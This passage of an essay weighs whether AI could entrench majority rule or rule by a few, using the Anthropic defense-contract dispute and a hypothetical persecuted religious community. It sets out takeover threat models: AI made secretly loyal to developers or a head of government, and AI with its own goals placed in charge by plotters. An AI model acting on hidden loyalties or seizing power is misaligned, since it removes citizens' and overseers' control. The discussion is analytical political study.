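The dispute does not show that the department was planning mass surveillance of Americans. A customer might want a contract without exceptions for many reasons, including a fear that the software will stop working mid-operation. Still, a promise to stay within the law offers little protection against a majority that writes the law. If a legislature bans the religious community's schools, using the software to track down the people who run them becomes lawful.

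Anthropic's restriction might not have protected the community either, because it covers mass surveillance, and an operation aimed at 2 percent of the population might not count as that.

Some people will think the department was right on principle. Voters can remove an elected government, but they have no say over who runs an AI company, and a company that can veto military policy is also a small group with power over everyone else. This objection is weaker when a company only declines to sell a product for one purpose and the government can look elsewhere. It would be much stronger if the government could not function without that company.

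Condition 5 depends most on how the law treats refusal. A police force that had to dismiss half its officers for disobeying an order would be badly weakened. But a government that can exclude any supplier whose AI might refuse can select for obedience before it gives the order. The technology trade association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

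### Who would give the orders

In practice, a minister, a general or a company's engineers would control the AI on the majority's behalf. Elections restrain such people only because others enforce the results. Officials count the votes, and soldiers obey the winner even if they preferred the loser. If AI has replaced these officials and soldiers, whoever controls it could ignore the majority as easily as the minority.

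Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to him personally instead of to the law. Developers could make AI systems secretly loyal to themselves. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's.

Like the risk of lock-in in general, this danger builds up over time. A country's police and army might be fully automated and obey whoever holds office. If each newly elected government then has a 5 percent chance of trying to stay in power illegally, and nothing can stop one that tries, there is a 64 percent chance that one of the first 20 governments will end elections. On these assumptions, majority rule backed by obedient AI will probably give way to rule by a few.

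One reply is that the people who first control such a system may not want to rule. The scientists who built the atomic bomb did not use it to take over the United States. Similarly, an agency with overwhelmingly powerful AI might hand it to the elected government, or the government might step in before the AI became that powerful. The comparison has limits, since an atomic bomb cannot be used to arrest journalists or run a ministry. Handing the AI to the government also leaves open the problem of what the head of that government would do with it.

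A second reply is that a small group would take an enormous risk by trusting AI systems to seize power with very few people checking what they did. If the systems had goals of their own, the plotters might accidentally put them in charge. This risk could deter a cautious group, but it does not help the majority if the group goes ahead anyway.

Divided control is a more practical answer. For instance, a legislature could require the police AI to obey only court-approved orders, and have separate teams inspect its training. Goldstein and Salib, who doubt that a dominant institution could arise in a liberal democracy, count on checks of this kind. But rules about who may use an AI are weak if the AI obeys its operator above all, like an army that puts its commander's wishes before the constitution. The rules therefore have to shape how the AI behaves, and lawmakers have to impose them while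 they can still enforce them.

Developers might go further and train the AI to refuse any order that violated civil liberties, whoever gave it. If nobody could switch off this refusal, a would-be dictator couldn't, but nobody could correct a mistake in it either, and a mistake that seemed minor at first might affect people for a very long time. If a legislature could change the rule, a majority could use that power to remove the protection.

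These replies don't remove the danger, but they suggest that it depends on choices about access and training. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often those choices would go wrong. If AI replaced only some of the people a government relies on, the public would still have some hold over its rulers through the rest. The argument that rule by a few is the likelier result is strongest when condition 5 holds completely.

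Cederborg's thought experiment avoids this problem because his AI has no operator who could redirect it. A real permanent majority would need a similar AI, one that follows the vote count and not the people who run it. Engineers who could build that could presumably also build an AI that upholds a constitution with protections for minorities. The choice between the two would be political, and people would probably have to make it before either system was in place.

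The religious community might not notice much difference between rule by the majority and rule by a small group that had seized power. The small group could keep the community's schools closed because it shared the majority's dislike, or because persecution was popular and kept the public content. It could also reopen them without worrying about the next election. But the remedies differ. Under majority rule, the minority needs rights that a popular vote cannot remove. When a small group rules, everyone needs protection, which requires elections the group cannot cancel.

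### From a tilted default to enforcement

A default tilted toward the majority could make enforcement more likely. Suppose 48 people in 100 want to close the community's schools, and several years of slanted answers persuade another three. A vote to close the schools that would have failed now passes. Officials who have heard the same answers may also be less likely to object. And a government could demand the profiles that personalized assistants keep of their users.

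Even so, a chatbot's leaning towards the majority does not close a school. Somebody with authority has to forbid something, attach a penalty and give an agency the means to find those who disobey. That is a political decision, which companies cannot make by training their models badly. A majority can make it without chatbots, just as Prothro and Grigg's voters decided without AI that an elected Communist should not take office.

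Moving from a biased default to enforced silence also tends to leave evidence. A ban needs a law or a decree, and the equipment needs a budget. Even in China, Beraja and colleagues could count 28,023 police contracts with facial-recognition companies, largely because the finance ministry kept a database of them. Anthropic's dispute became public through official notices and court cases. A government can classify its contracts, but it would struggle to punish a whole community for years without anybody noticing. Police budgets, contract terms and new criminal offences may therefore give better early warning of enforced suppression than another test of a chatbot's bias.
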